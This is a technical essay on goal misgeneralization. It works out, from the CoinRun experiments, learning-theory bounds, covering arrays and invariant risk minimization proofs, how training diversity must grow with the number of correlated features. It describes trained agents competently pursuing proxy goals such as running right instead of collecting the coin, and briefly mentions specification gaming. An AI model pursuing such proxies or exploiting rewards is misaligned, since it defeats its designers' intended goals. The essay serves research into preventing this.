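# How the diversity of training environments needed to separate a goal from its correlates grows with the number of correlated features

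## What it takes for training levels to tell a goal from its correlates

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training rewarded the right one. It happens because the right goal coincided with something else in the training data. If a game-playing agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the map, the agent may learn only to run right. A designer who notices the coincidence can break it by putting the coin elsewhere. But even the coin has several correlated features, and real-world goals have a great many that nobody has listed. How much more varied does training have to become as the number of correlated features grows?

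Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent, now usually a neural network, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The network's resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent trains on levels, each of which is one instance of the task, such as a game map, a maze, or a room. Levels of the same game share their rules but differ in their details.

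Researchers usually generate levels procedurally instead of drawing them by hand. A program makes each level from a random seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices, so making another level takes almost no extra work. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built 16 small video games this way, with generators that set the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The same method now works for language models. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) generated fictional worlds of invented people, articles about them written from templates, and questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" Rules alone produce the questions and the correct answers. Training on about 55,000 such questions made language models better at searching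 real Wikipedia articles.

Levels that are easy to produce are not necessarily informative, though. Kabra and colleagues added questions that identified people by their attributes. Although the questions differed from one another, the models learned to copy a rare attribute word for word into a single search that led to the right article, and they stopped breaking questions into steps.

A feature is any property of a level or situation that the agent can detect, such as an object's colour or position. A correlated feature goes along with the intended goal in training but need not do so afterwards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents met a new maze in every episode, but the object they had to reach, such as a red cross, kept the same colour and shape throughout. The researchers then put two objects into a maze, such as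 a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents tended to go to the object with the shape they had been trained on. In a similar test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The reward had left the choice open in both experiments, so the preference must have come from something else about the networks and the images. Researchers call a learning method's built-in preferences its inductive bias.

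### The coin at the right-hand end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, the game used as the running example here. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

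Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun to measure whether agents could cope with levels they had not seen. Langosco and colleagues used it to study which goal agents learned. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

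"Get the coin" is the intended goal here, and training correctly rewards it. "Go right" is a proxy goal, which is a different goal based on a correlated feature that earns the same or almost the same reward in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct.

That definition requires both a correct reward and competent behaviour. The correct reward separates the problem from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward that its designers got wrong. CoinRun agents were never rewarded for reaching a wall. Competence separates it from ordinary failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast two failures of one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down,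 it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed skilfully, incurred repeated penalties, and did far worse than random movement would have.

### Which levels can penalize the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies levels by whether pursuing a proxy goal can reduce reward on the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one of those policies falls short of the best possible performance on the intended goal by more than some amount C.

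A level is distinguishing if training on it would discourage an agent that follows the proxy, whether or not an agent that follows the intended goal would do badly by the proxy's standard. The definition is relative to a given proxy, so the same level can be distinguishing for "go right" but not for "go to the yellow thing". Moving the coin may not be enough to make a level distinguishing, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the displaced coin by accident. This happens often enough that Langosco and colleagues computed how frequently an agent that could not see the coin would collect it, and used that as their baseline.

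Suppose a designer generates a million CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. On every level, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that heads right take the same route and collect the same reward, so their total rewards are equal. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely before training should still think so after watching the agent finish all million levels, because each success was equally probable under either goal.

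The million levels do rule out memorization. An agent that had memorized when to jump on one map would fail on the next, so it has to learn to run, jump and dodge in general. Langosco and colleagues list a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on only a handful of levels would fail harmlessly on new ones because it would be incompetent. Training on more levels of the same kind can therefore produce an agent that fails by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

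What does training do with two policies that tie? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked this out for a simplified learner, a weighted mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only the weights. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two policies that share the highest average training reward r\*, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies with less than the top reward fade away. For the two that tie, the logarithm of the ratio w₁/w₂ changes at the rate

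(w₁ − w₂) × (r\* − R).

As long as the mixture still contains some weaker policy, r\* exceeds R, and the rate is positive whenever the first policy started ahead. So training removes neither policy and widens any initial lead. If "go right" is easier for a network to learn, more levels with the coin at the right can only widen its lead. A real network builds its policies as it learns instead of choosing among finished ones, so the formula is at best a sketch of what happens in CoinRun. It agrees with Shah and colleagues' general account, in which inductive bias and random initialization determine which function the network learns among those that fit the training data equally well.

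The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing for a given proxy goal. It was zero in the million-level example, but a positive α may still be too small. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best and worst possible scores on a level are 1 and 0. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of perfection, say within ε of the best achievable average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. For example, if ε is 0.02 and the coin has moved in 1% of levels, an agent could ignore the coin in all of those levels and still score within ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem showing that this outcome is possible, but their model leaves out inductive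 bias, so the theorem doesn't show how likely it is.

### Three quantities under one name

Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least three different things, and much of the apparent disagreement about how much diversity an agent needs comes from treating them as the same.

One kind of diversity is the number of distinct levels. Cobbe and colleagues varied this in CoinRun, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, of which their agent met roughly two million. Such experiments measure the generalization gap, which is performance on training levels minus performance on unseen levels from the same generator. In the later 16-game suite, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The gap cannot detect that an agent has learned a correlate of the goal if the correlate holds in both sets of levels. The original CoinRun generator always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that ran right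 and ignored coins would have had a perfect score and a gap of zero. Langosco and colleagues are referring to this kind of variety when they write that level variety "alone is insufficient to prevent goal misgeneralization".

The share of training levels in which the goal and its proxy don't coincide also matters. Researchers measure its effect by mixing such levels into a training set where the two otherwise coincide, then testing on levels where they don't. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Multiplying this share by the total number of levels gives the number that distinguish the goal from its proxy, so 100,000 levels contain about 2,000 distinguishing ones at a share of 2% and none at a share of zero.

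The remaining quantity, the number of data environments, comes from the theory of invariant learning, which mostly concerns classifying data and involves no agents. A data environment is one source of data with its own correlations, and it may contain any number of examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a classifier can succeed by relying on the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the appearance of cows stays the same. A learner that knows which country each photograph came from can use that variation to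 learn to ignore the grass. Shuffling the two collections together, as is common practice, removes that information.

The learner needs this help even though a fifth of the cows in the first country are already off the grass and count against the landscape rule, much as a displaced coin counts against running right. An agent that gets the coin earns all the reward available in CoinRun, but a classifier that looks only at the animal will misjudge some blurred or distant ones. On those, the grass helps on average as long as the data come from the same mix of places, so removing that advantage takes photographs from different mixes rather than more from the same one.

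Theorists therefore count sources of data rather than examples. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, define the environment complexity of a learning method as the number of data environments it needs before it recovers a predictor that ignores the correlated features. They assume infinitely many examples from each environment so that a shortage of examples cannot affect the count. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that the number of environments matters less than how much their correlations differ. If the correlations do not differ at all, the features that truly predict the answer can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. For example, if 80% of the cows photographed in each of ten countries are on grass, the ten countries are no more useful than one for separating cows from grass. In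 CoinRun, a data environment would be a whole level generator with its own distribution of coin positions, and ten generators that all put the coin at the right-hand end would be no more useful than one.

A curve from game levels, a theorem about data sources and an experiment with displaced coins can each give a figure for how much diversity is enough, but the figures are in different units, so ten thousand levels and a 2% share do not contradict each other.

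### From one correlate to many

The discussion so far has involved one proxy that the designer knew about, but even CoinRun has more than one. In training, the coin was both at the right-hand end of the level and next to a wall. To separate these two correlates, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far, so its behaviour followed the direction and not the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had picked up a different correlate of the coin from the one that guided the agent's behaviour.

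Moving the coin to a random place breaks both of these at once, but it doesn't vary the coin's colour, its shape, or anything else the training coins share. A designer with a complete list of these features could vary them all, but Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment as a core difficulty, and point out that people often fail to do this even in image classification.

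Let p be the number of correlated features. Each feature defines a proxy goal with its own distinguishing share, and combinations of features define further proxies. How the required diversity grows with p depends on how many proxies a single level or data environment can provide evidence against at once. If each new level separates the goal from about half of the features still correlated with it, the requirement grows like log p. If every feature needs separate evidence, it grows like p. If the agent has to see every combination of present and absent features, it grows like 2 to the power p. For ten features, these three rates give about 4, 10 and 1,024. For a hundred features, they give about 7, 100 and a number with 31 digits.

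## Counting how many levels rule out the rival goals

Suppose every feature of a level is binary, such as whether the walls are dark or light, whether an enemy is present, and whether the coin is at the right or left end. Then p features can combine in 2^p ways, and each added feature doubles the number. Twenty features have 1,048,576 combinations, and forty have about a trillion. A program could generate every combination of twenty features, since CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply of levels trained on about two million. Covering forty features would take about half a million times as many levels as that. Random generation requires even more levels, because some combinations repeat before others appear. If each of twenty features is equally likely to take either value, it takes about 19 million random levels to have a 99% chance of seeing every combination.

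The advantage of full enumeration is that it assumes nothing about the learner. An agent could seek the coin in every combination of features but one, and run right in that one. Training can penalize this agent only on a level with that exact combination. A learner that is as likely to form this rule as any other therefore needs all 2^p levels. But few people expect real learners to be like that, and ruling out a shorter list of proxies takes far fewer levels.

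### Proxies that rest on one feature

Suppose there are p proxy goals, each based on one feature, such as "go right", "go to the wall", or "go to the yellow thing". Assume that the generator draws levels independently, that each proxy conflicts with the intended goal in the same share α of levels, and that the learner permanently drops a proxy after a single level in which following it reduces reward.

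A given proxy gets through one level with probability 1 − α, and through N levels with probability (1 − α)^N. The chance that at least one of the p proxies gets through cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

p(1 − α)^N.

Suppose the designer will accept a chance δ that a proxy survives. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for N gives N = ln(p/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)). This is at most ln(p/δ)/α, and close to it when α is small.

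With a thousand features and δ = 0.01, the designer needs 17 levels if α is 1/2, and about 1,150 if α is 0.01. If α is zero, the probability of getting through stays at 1 however many levels there are, so no finite number is enough. (The million CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right were a case of this.)

This argument is standard in learning theory. Mohri proves it for any finite set of candidate rules in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, and lecture slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, credit the theorem to Haussler in 1988. In the slides, a rule is bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, and ε takes the place of α.

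The number of levels needed grows slowly with the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million raises it from 17 to 27 when α is 1/2, and from about 1,150 to about 1,830 when α is 0.01. Rare disagreement raises the number much more, since halving a small α doubles it. If the features have different shares, the smallest share largely determines the total. Ruling out a single feature that disagrees with the goal in one level out of ten thousand takes about 46,000 levels at the same δ, even if the first 17 levels rule out the other 999.

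This bound holds whether or not the features vary independently, because the sum of the separate chances is an upper limit either way. But the number of levels required depends on whether α stays the same as p grows. Suppose a generator starts from a standard level and changes one feature each time, picked at random from the thousand. Then α is 1/1,000, and the requirement rises to about 11,500 levels. With p features, it grows like p ln p, slightly faster than in proportion to p. Both this generator and the one that needed 17 levels vary a thousand features. A designer with a complete list of the features could do better than either by building one level in which all thousand point away from the coin, which would eliminate every single-feature proxy.

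### Proxies that combine features

An agent may also learn a rule that combines features, such as "go left if the walls are dark and there is an enemy, otherwise go right". We can't work out how often such a rule disagrees with the goal from how often each feature does, because the combination can track the coin much more closely than either feature alone.

Randomizing the goal itself avoids this problem. For each level, the program puts the coin at the left or right end with equal probability, independently of everything else in the level. Any rule that guesses the coin's end from the other features is then right half the time, however complex the rule is and however correlated the features are with one another. The designer doesn't need to know what the features are. If the learner can form H such rules, the chance that any of them fits all N levels is at most H/2^N, so log₂(H/δ) levels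 are enough to keep that chance at or below δ.

So the requirement depends on how many rules the learner can form. If each rule joins two features with "and", a thousand features make 499,500 pairs. Each feature in a pair can count as present or absent, which gives four rules per pair and about two million in total. Twenty-eight levels are enough to rule them out with 99% confidence. If a rule may join any number of features, it can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^p rules. An unrestricted rule can give either answer for each of the 2^p combinations of features, so there are 2^(2^p) of those. The table shows the number of levels that the formula gives for δ = 0.01.

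| Rules the learner can form | Number of rules | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | p | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Two features joined by "and" | 2p(p − 1) | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Any number joined by "and" | 3^p | 23 | 166 | 1,592 |
| Every possible rule | 2^(2^p) | 1,031 | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |

The requirement grows with the logarithm of p in the top two rows and in proportion to p in the next, and is slightly above 2^p in the last. Mohri gives an example of the "any number joined by and" case without the random goal. With ten features, 149 examples are enough for a 98% chance that any rule that still fits them is wrong at most 10% of the time.

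These numbers of levels are sufficient, but Mohri warns that the bound is loose when the set of rules is large. The bottom row is far higher than needed to eliminate rules that ignore the coin. No such rule can fit two levels that match in every feature but have the coin at opposite ends. With twenty features, each present half the time, about 4,400 random levels give a 99% chance of including such a pair, whereas the formula gives about a million. The number needed still grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(p/2), but much more slowly than the formula's figure.

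A proxy can also involve the coin, such as "get the coin, except in levels with dark walls and an enemy, where you go right". If all settings are equally likely, the exception applies in a quarter of levels and loses reward in half of those, so α for this proxy is 1/8. Each further condition on the exception halves α again. For a thousand features, the survival bound gives about 144 levels to rule out every exception with two conditions, about 400 for three, about 134,000 for ten, and about 240 million for twenty. The number of levels needed grows exponentially with the number of conditions but only logarithmically with the number of features.

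Mohri notes that log₂ H is the number of bits needed to write down one rule from the set. By the formula, a small network with a million 32-bit weights would therefore need about 32 million levels with randomly placed coins. But the agents in Cobbe and colleagues' 16 games closed most of their generalization gap with around 10,000 levels, so training evidently doesn't choose freely among all the rules a network could represent. As Kanade (2017) observes in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, a learner without any restriction could memorize its data. The useful value of H is the number of rules that training might plausibly arrive at, and nobody knows how to count those for a network. The formula is best read as showing how fast the number of levels needed grows with the number of rules the learner can form.

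### Levels that show every pair of settings

Software testers face the same counting problem. A program with a thousand on-off options has 2^1,000 configurations, and a fault may appear only when two particular options are combined. Testers use a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor. For any t columns, every possible combination of settings appears in at least one row. To test every pair of factors, t is 2.

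Four on-off factors have 16 combinations, but five tests can cover every pair of settings. One test has all four factors off, and each of the other four has exactly one factor off. For any two factors, the five tests include both off, both on, and each one on without the other.

The saving becomes very large with more factors, because every test shows one setting of every pair at once. With a thousand factors, a single test contains 499,500 pair settings, and there are only about two million to cover. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum, which several mathematicians found independently around 1970. The smallest number of tests for k binary factors is the least n for which the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ things (n/2 rounded up) from n − 1 is at least k. For n = 13, there are 792 ways to choose 7 things from 12, which is too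 few for a thousand factors. For n = 14, there are 1,716 ways to choose 7 from 13, so 14 tests cover all pairs for up to 1,716 factors.

The construction is simple enough to check by hand. Every factor is off in the first row, and each factor is on in a different set of seven of the remaining 13 rows. Any two factors are both off in the first row, and both on in at least one other row because two sets of seven rows out of 13 must overlap. Since the sets are different but equally large, each factor is also on in some row where the other is off.

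Random levels also work, but more of them are needed. With a thousand fair binary factors, a 99% chance of covering every pair takes 67 random levels, nearly five times the 14 needed when a designer plans them. However, the designer can plan only for factors that are on the list.

For larger groups, the minimum number of rows still grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, k, but the multiplier rises steeply with group size. According to Lawrence and colleagues, when k is very large the minimum lies between 3.21 and 7.6 times log₂ k for covering every group of three, and between 29 and 220 times log₂ k for every group of six. Their upper multiplier for groups of four was 32.2, which *Covering Array Bounds Using Analytical Techniques* (2014) lowered to 27.32. Since log₂ of a thousand is about 10, covering every group of six among a thousand factors should take between 300 and 2,200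 levels, though these multipliers are strictly valid only in the limit as k grows. An array that covers every group of t factors needs at least 2^t rows, because a single group has that many settings. When t equals the total number of factors, the array is again the full list of combinations.

Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, work through a case with 54 factors, three settings each, where the tests must cover every combination of settings for any six factors. There are almost 19 billion of these six-way combinations and about 6 × 10^25 possible tests. They show that 13,162 tests are enough. Their method starts with 12,402 random tests, which cover nearly all the six-way combinations, and then adds one test for each combination still missing. By the standard argument, purely random generation would need 17,236 tests, because late in the process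 a random test rarely covers anything new. A designer of training levels might likewise generate levels at random first, then build specific levels for whatever the generator has missed.

To use an array against proxies, the designer should make the coin's position one of the factors. An array that covers every group of three factors then shows each pair of other settings with the coin at the left and again at the right. Penalizing every proxy of the form "get the coin, except when this and that" requires this coverage.

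Covering all the pairs does not remove all the correlations, though. Take three factors: whether the coin is at the left, whether the walls are dark, and whether there is an enemy. These four levels cover every pair of settings:

- coin right, light walls, no enemy
- coin left, dark walls, no enemy
- coin left, light walls, enemy
- coin right, dark walls, enemy

Yet in all four levels, the coin is at the left exactly when the level has dark walls or an enemy but not both. The same problem can arise with any number of features. Lawrence and colleagues describe an array that covers every group of k − 1 factors out of k by including only the rows in which an even number of factors are on. For the coin's position and twenty other features, this array has about a million levels and covers every group of twenty factors. A learner could still predict the coin's position perfectly by checking whether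 the number of other features present is odd or even. A network seems unlikely to learn that rule when "get the coin" is available, but this is a judgement about the network's inductive bias, and coverage doesn't guarantee it.

Whether small groups are enough is therefore an empirical question. In software, Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most errors come from interactions among a few parameters. *TestifAI* (2026), which covers testing deep learning systems against combined image disturbances and the like, treats this as an assumption of the method and notes that larger groups require more computation.

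Some encouraging evidence comes from *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, in which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, following an instruction that named all three. There are 64 such tasks. Training on 16 of them, chosen so that every pair of choices appeared exactly once, gave a success rate of 78.2% on the 48 tasks the robot had never practised. Training on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, gave 78.6%. Success on new tasks was below 1% after training on four tasks and about 24% after eight, even though these smaller sets included every object, container and button at least once. Among training sets of equal size, the robot generally did better on a new task if it had seen more of that task's pairs.

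The three steps in this experiment were independent of one another, which is the easiest case for pairwise coverage. Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to need coverage of larger groups. They also tried a task in which the right container for one object depended on where the other object was going. They concluded that the training set then has to cover the relation between the choices, not just a variety of objects and containers.

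### More features than levels

The survival bound can also be applied to a fixed number of levels and a growing number of features. If the generator sets features at random, independently of the coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the coin's position in all ten of ten levels. On average, about one in a thousand such features will match perfectly, so a million features will produce nearly a thousand matches. A learner that sees only those ten levels cannot tell that these matches are coincidences.

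Statisticians know the effect from wide data, meaning data with more variables than observations. Fan, Han and Liu (2013, *Challenges of Big Data analysis*) repeatedly simulated 60 observations of independent variables and recorded the largest correlation between the first variable and any other. Having eight times as many variables raised it only modestly, as the typical largest value for their set-up works out at about 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48 with 6,400. Combining variables had a much larger effect. When they searched for the best weighted sum of four irrelevant variables out of 6,400, they found sums that were practically indistinguishable from the first variable. There are about 70 trillion ways to choose the four, and the number of candidate rules is what matters, as it is with proxy goals.

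*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that with a fixed number of observations, the largest correlation between the target and an irrelevant variable can approach 1 as the number of variables grows without limit. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the best fit that can arise by chance, which depends on the number of observations, the total number of variables, and how many of them the fitted rule may combine.

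In a well-known paper, *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue that larger datasets contain more meaningless correlations. This seems at first to contradict the survival bound, because it suggests that generating more levels would make things worse. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. For instance, the eight-digit string 01100110 doesn't contain three equally spaced digits that are the same, but every nine-digit binary string does. The length alone guarantees the pattern, even in a randomly generated string. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data.

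But the patterns in these theorems occupy some part of the data, which the analyst has to search for, whereas a proxy goal has to hold up in all or nearly all of the training levels. A larger collection of levels contains more subsets in which the coin happens to appear with dark walls, but the coin is less likely to appear with them in every level. More levels therefore help rule out chance correlates, while more features or more complicated rules make them more likely if the number of levels stays the same. Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, sensibly suggest calculating how many patterns are unavoidable and paying attention only to the excess. In any large group of people, for example, at least about a quarter of all possible trios consist of three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, so finding a quarter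 is not evidence of a real pattern.

Simple chance correlates are hardly a concern in procedurally generated games. Given a million random binary features, the best match typically agrees with the coin's position in 48 out of 60 levels (80%), but in only about 52% of 10,000 levels. Chance correlates are a greater danger when levels take a lot of work to produce, as when a person has to demonstrate each task to a robot. If the generator itself ties a feature to the goal, however, adding more levels from that generator doesn't weaken the correlation.

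### When the assumptions fail

The bound requires independent draws, but real training data often come in batches. Suppose a household robot trains on 10,000 tasks in 20 homes, and some features, such as the floor or the kind of door handle, are the same for every task in a home. The robot has had only 20 draws of those features, however many tasks it did in each home. If each of a thousand such features disagrees with the goal in one home out of ten, on average about 120 of them will agree with it in all 20 homes. For batched data, N should therefore be the number of separate sources. The proofs about particular learning methods count sources for a related reason.

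Some combinations may also be impossible. A generator cannot put the coin inside a solid wall, and a level without enemies has no enemy speed. Testers can allow for such restrictions. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid and 9 tests cover every valid pair. Leaving out the impossible combinations is harmless if they are impossible everywhere. But if only the generator rules them out and the agent later meets them in use, a proxy that fails only on those combinations will have passed every test. In that case, α is zero in training for a combination even though each of its features varied freely.

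The count also assumes that each proxy either agrees with the goal exactly or disagrees with it in a sizable share of levels, but many will fall in between. After 10,000 levels, the bound gives the designer 99% confidence that every surviving rule out of two million disagrees with the goal in less than about 0.2% of levels from the same generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are most concerned with deployments in which nearly all the levels are distinguishing although hardly any were in training, and a rule that disagrees with the goal in 0.2% of training levels could disagree with it constantly in such a deployment. Random placement can also be less effective than it looks. If the coin is random in only 2% of levels and has two possible positions, it contradicts "go right" in 1% of them, and ruling out the two million "this and that" rules then takes about 1,900 levels instead of 28. Accidental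 hits on the displaced coin lower the effective α further.

The least realistic assumption is that a learner drops a proxy after one counterexample. This would also be a bad policy if rewards were ever wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that rewards are reliable in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies, but acknowledge that in practice designers may misspecify rewards in such corner cases. If one level in a thousand gave the wrong reward, such a learner would have only about a one in three chance of keeping the intended goal through 1,150 levels.

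A learner that tolerates errors has to compare error rates, which takes more data. In Mohri's bound for this case, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. By this bound, the designer needs about 244,000 levels, compared with 1,150 before, to measure the error rates of a thousand proxies to within half a percentage point, which is enough to tell a 1% error rate from zero. Better inequalities for small error rates would reduce this figure considerably. The number of levels needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies.

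The same is true if the learner needs some fixed number of counterexamples to each proxy. If it needs a hundred, then with a thousand features and α = 0.01 it takes about 15,000 levels. That is only 13 times the 1,150 levels needed for one counterexample to each proxy, because those 1,150 levels already contain 11 or 12 counterexamples to a typical proxy. The equivalent in test design is a covering array that includes each combination several times. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) recommends these arrays for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and proves that they too can be small when the group size and number of settings are fixed.

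If the learner responds to the share of counterexamples rather than their number, repetition doesn't help, and the designer would have to raise α or train closer to the optimum. The condition in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, that α is no larger than ε, doesn't involve the number of levels.

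## Proofs about how many differing data sources a learner needs

When a correlated feature improves predictions, as grass does when a cow is blurred, a learner needs data environments (mostly called "environments" in this section) with different correlations. Theorists have worked out how many environments several learning methods need. For d correlated features, usually called spurious features, the answers range from two to more than d.

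### One classifier for every environment

Most of this work starts from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. IRM splits a predictor into a representation, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Among these representations, it chooses the one with the lowest average error, called risk.

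In their first example, X₁ is random with variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus independent noise with the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so X₂ fails the test, as does using both quantities together. Yet X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ in both environments, with an error variance just under 1, compared with 10 or 20 for X₁. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, and its predictions become unreliable if something later sets X₂ to an arbitrary value.

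Checking every possible classifier in every environment is too hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version checks only whether multiplying the predictor's output by a constant would reduce the error in any environment. If it would, the method adds a penalty.

For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that passes the test in all its training environments will pass in all others if there are more than D − r + D/r training environments, where D is the number of values in the raw input and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. The training environments must also differ from one another in enough directions. With 100 input values, the threshold is 52 if the representation keeps 50 features and 100 if it keeps 10. For a photograph with a million pixels, it could be close to a million.

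They call this result pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. In the best-known experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as low or high. The digit agreed with the label 75% of the time, and its colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. But colour is a single spurious feature, so this success is weak evidence that two environments would be enough for problems with hundreds of spurious features.

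### Why each environment removes one direction

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used the number of spurious dimensions, d, which is more relevant than the size of the input. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1. The averages of the invariant features depend on the label in the same way in every environment, while the averages of the d spurious features depend on it differently in each one. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the learner sees an unknown mixture of them. It has unlimited data from each environment and knows which environment each example came from.

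If the mixture is linear, IRM provably finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer, as long as the environments' spurious averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features passes IRM's invariance test and has lower risk than the right one. IRM will then select the wrong predictor even with perfect optimization.

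For example, suppose an animal's shape gives a score that averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The ground and sky also give scores, and all three have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. For cows, the ground and sky scores average 1.5 and 0.5 in one country, and 0.5 and 1.5 in another. For camels, the signs are reversed. Neither the ground nor the sky passes the test alone, because the best weight for each differs between the countries. But their sum averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels in both countries, so its best weight is the same in both and it passes.

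Judging by shape alone is right 84% of the time. Adding the shape, ground and sky scores is right 96% of the time in both countries, so IRM selects that rule. Even the ground and sky scores alone would be right 92% of the time. In a third country where the ground and sky scores average −1 for cows, adding all three scores is right only 28% of the time.

Training data from one more country could have prevented this. If the ground and sky scores there averaged 1 and 0.5 for cows, their sum would be 1.5 instead of 2, and no other weighted sum of the two would match across all three countries. In general, a weighted sum of d spurious features has d weights. Each environment after the first adds one equation, requiring the sum to have the same average as in the first. With d or fewer environments there are at most d − 1 equations, so some nonzero choice of weights satisfies them all. With d +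 1 sufficiently different environments, the only solution gives every spurious feature a weight of zero.

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) use this count in a very short proof for a related method, without assuming Gaussian noise. Their method requires the average product of the predictor's output and the label to be the same in every environment. For a linear predictor, this gives exactly the equations above. They also work through an example with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, which should be enough. In this example, the practical version of IRM has four solutions, and one of the wrong ones has a lower training error than the right one. Huh and Baidya's condition allows only predictors that ignore the spurious feature.

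The number of environments needed grows linearly with the number of spurious features because the learner can combine features. A learner that could use only one feature at a time would need two environments, however many spurious features there were, provided that every feature's correlation differed between the two. Counting levels led to a similar divide between proxies that use one feature and proxies that combine many.

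The wrong predictors also don't improve gradually as environments are added. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only spurious features can beat the right one in training. In their numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

### Getting more out of each environment

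IRM's test extracts one equation from each environment, but the data contain more information. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the positions of the examples. Its first algorithm computes the average position of the positively labeled examples in each environment. These averages differ between environments only in spurious directions, so the algorithm finds those directions, discards them, and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. When the averages of the two classes mirror each other, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the algorithm still needs d + 1 environments, because the differences among fewer averages cannot span all d spurious directions.

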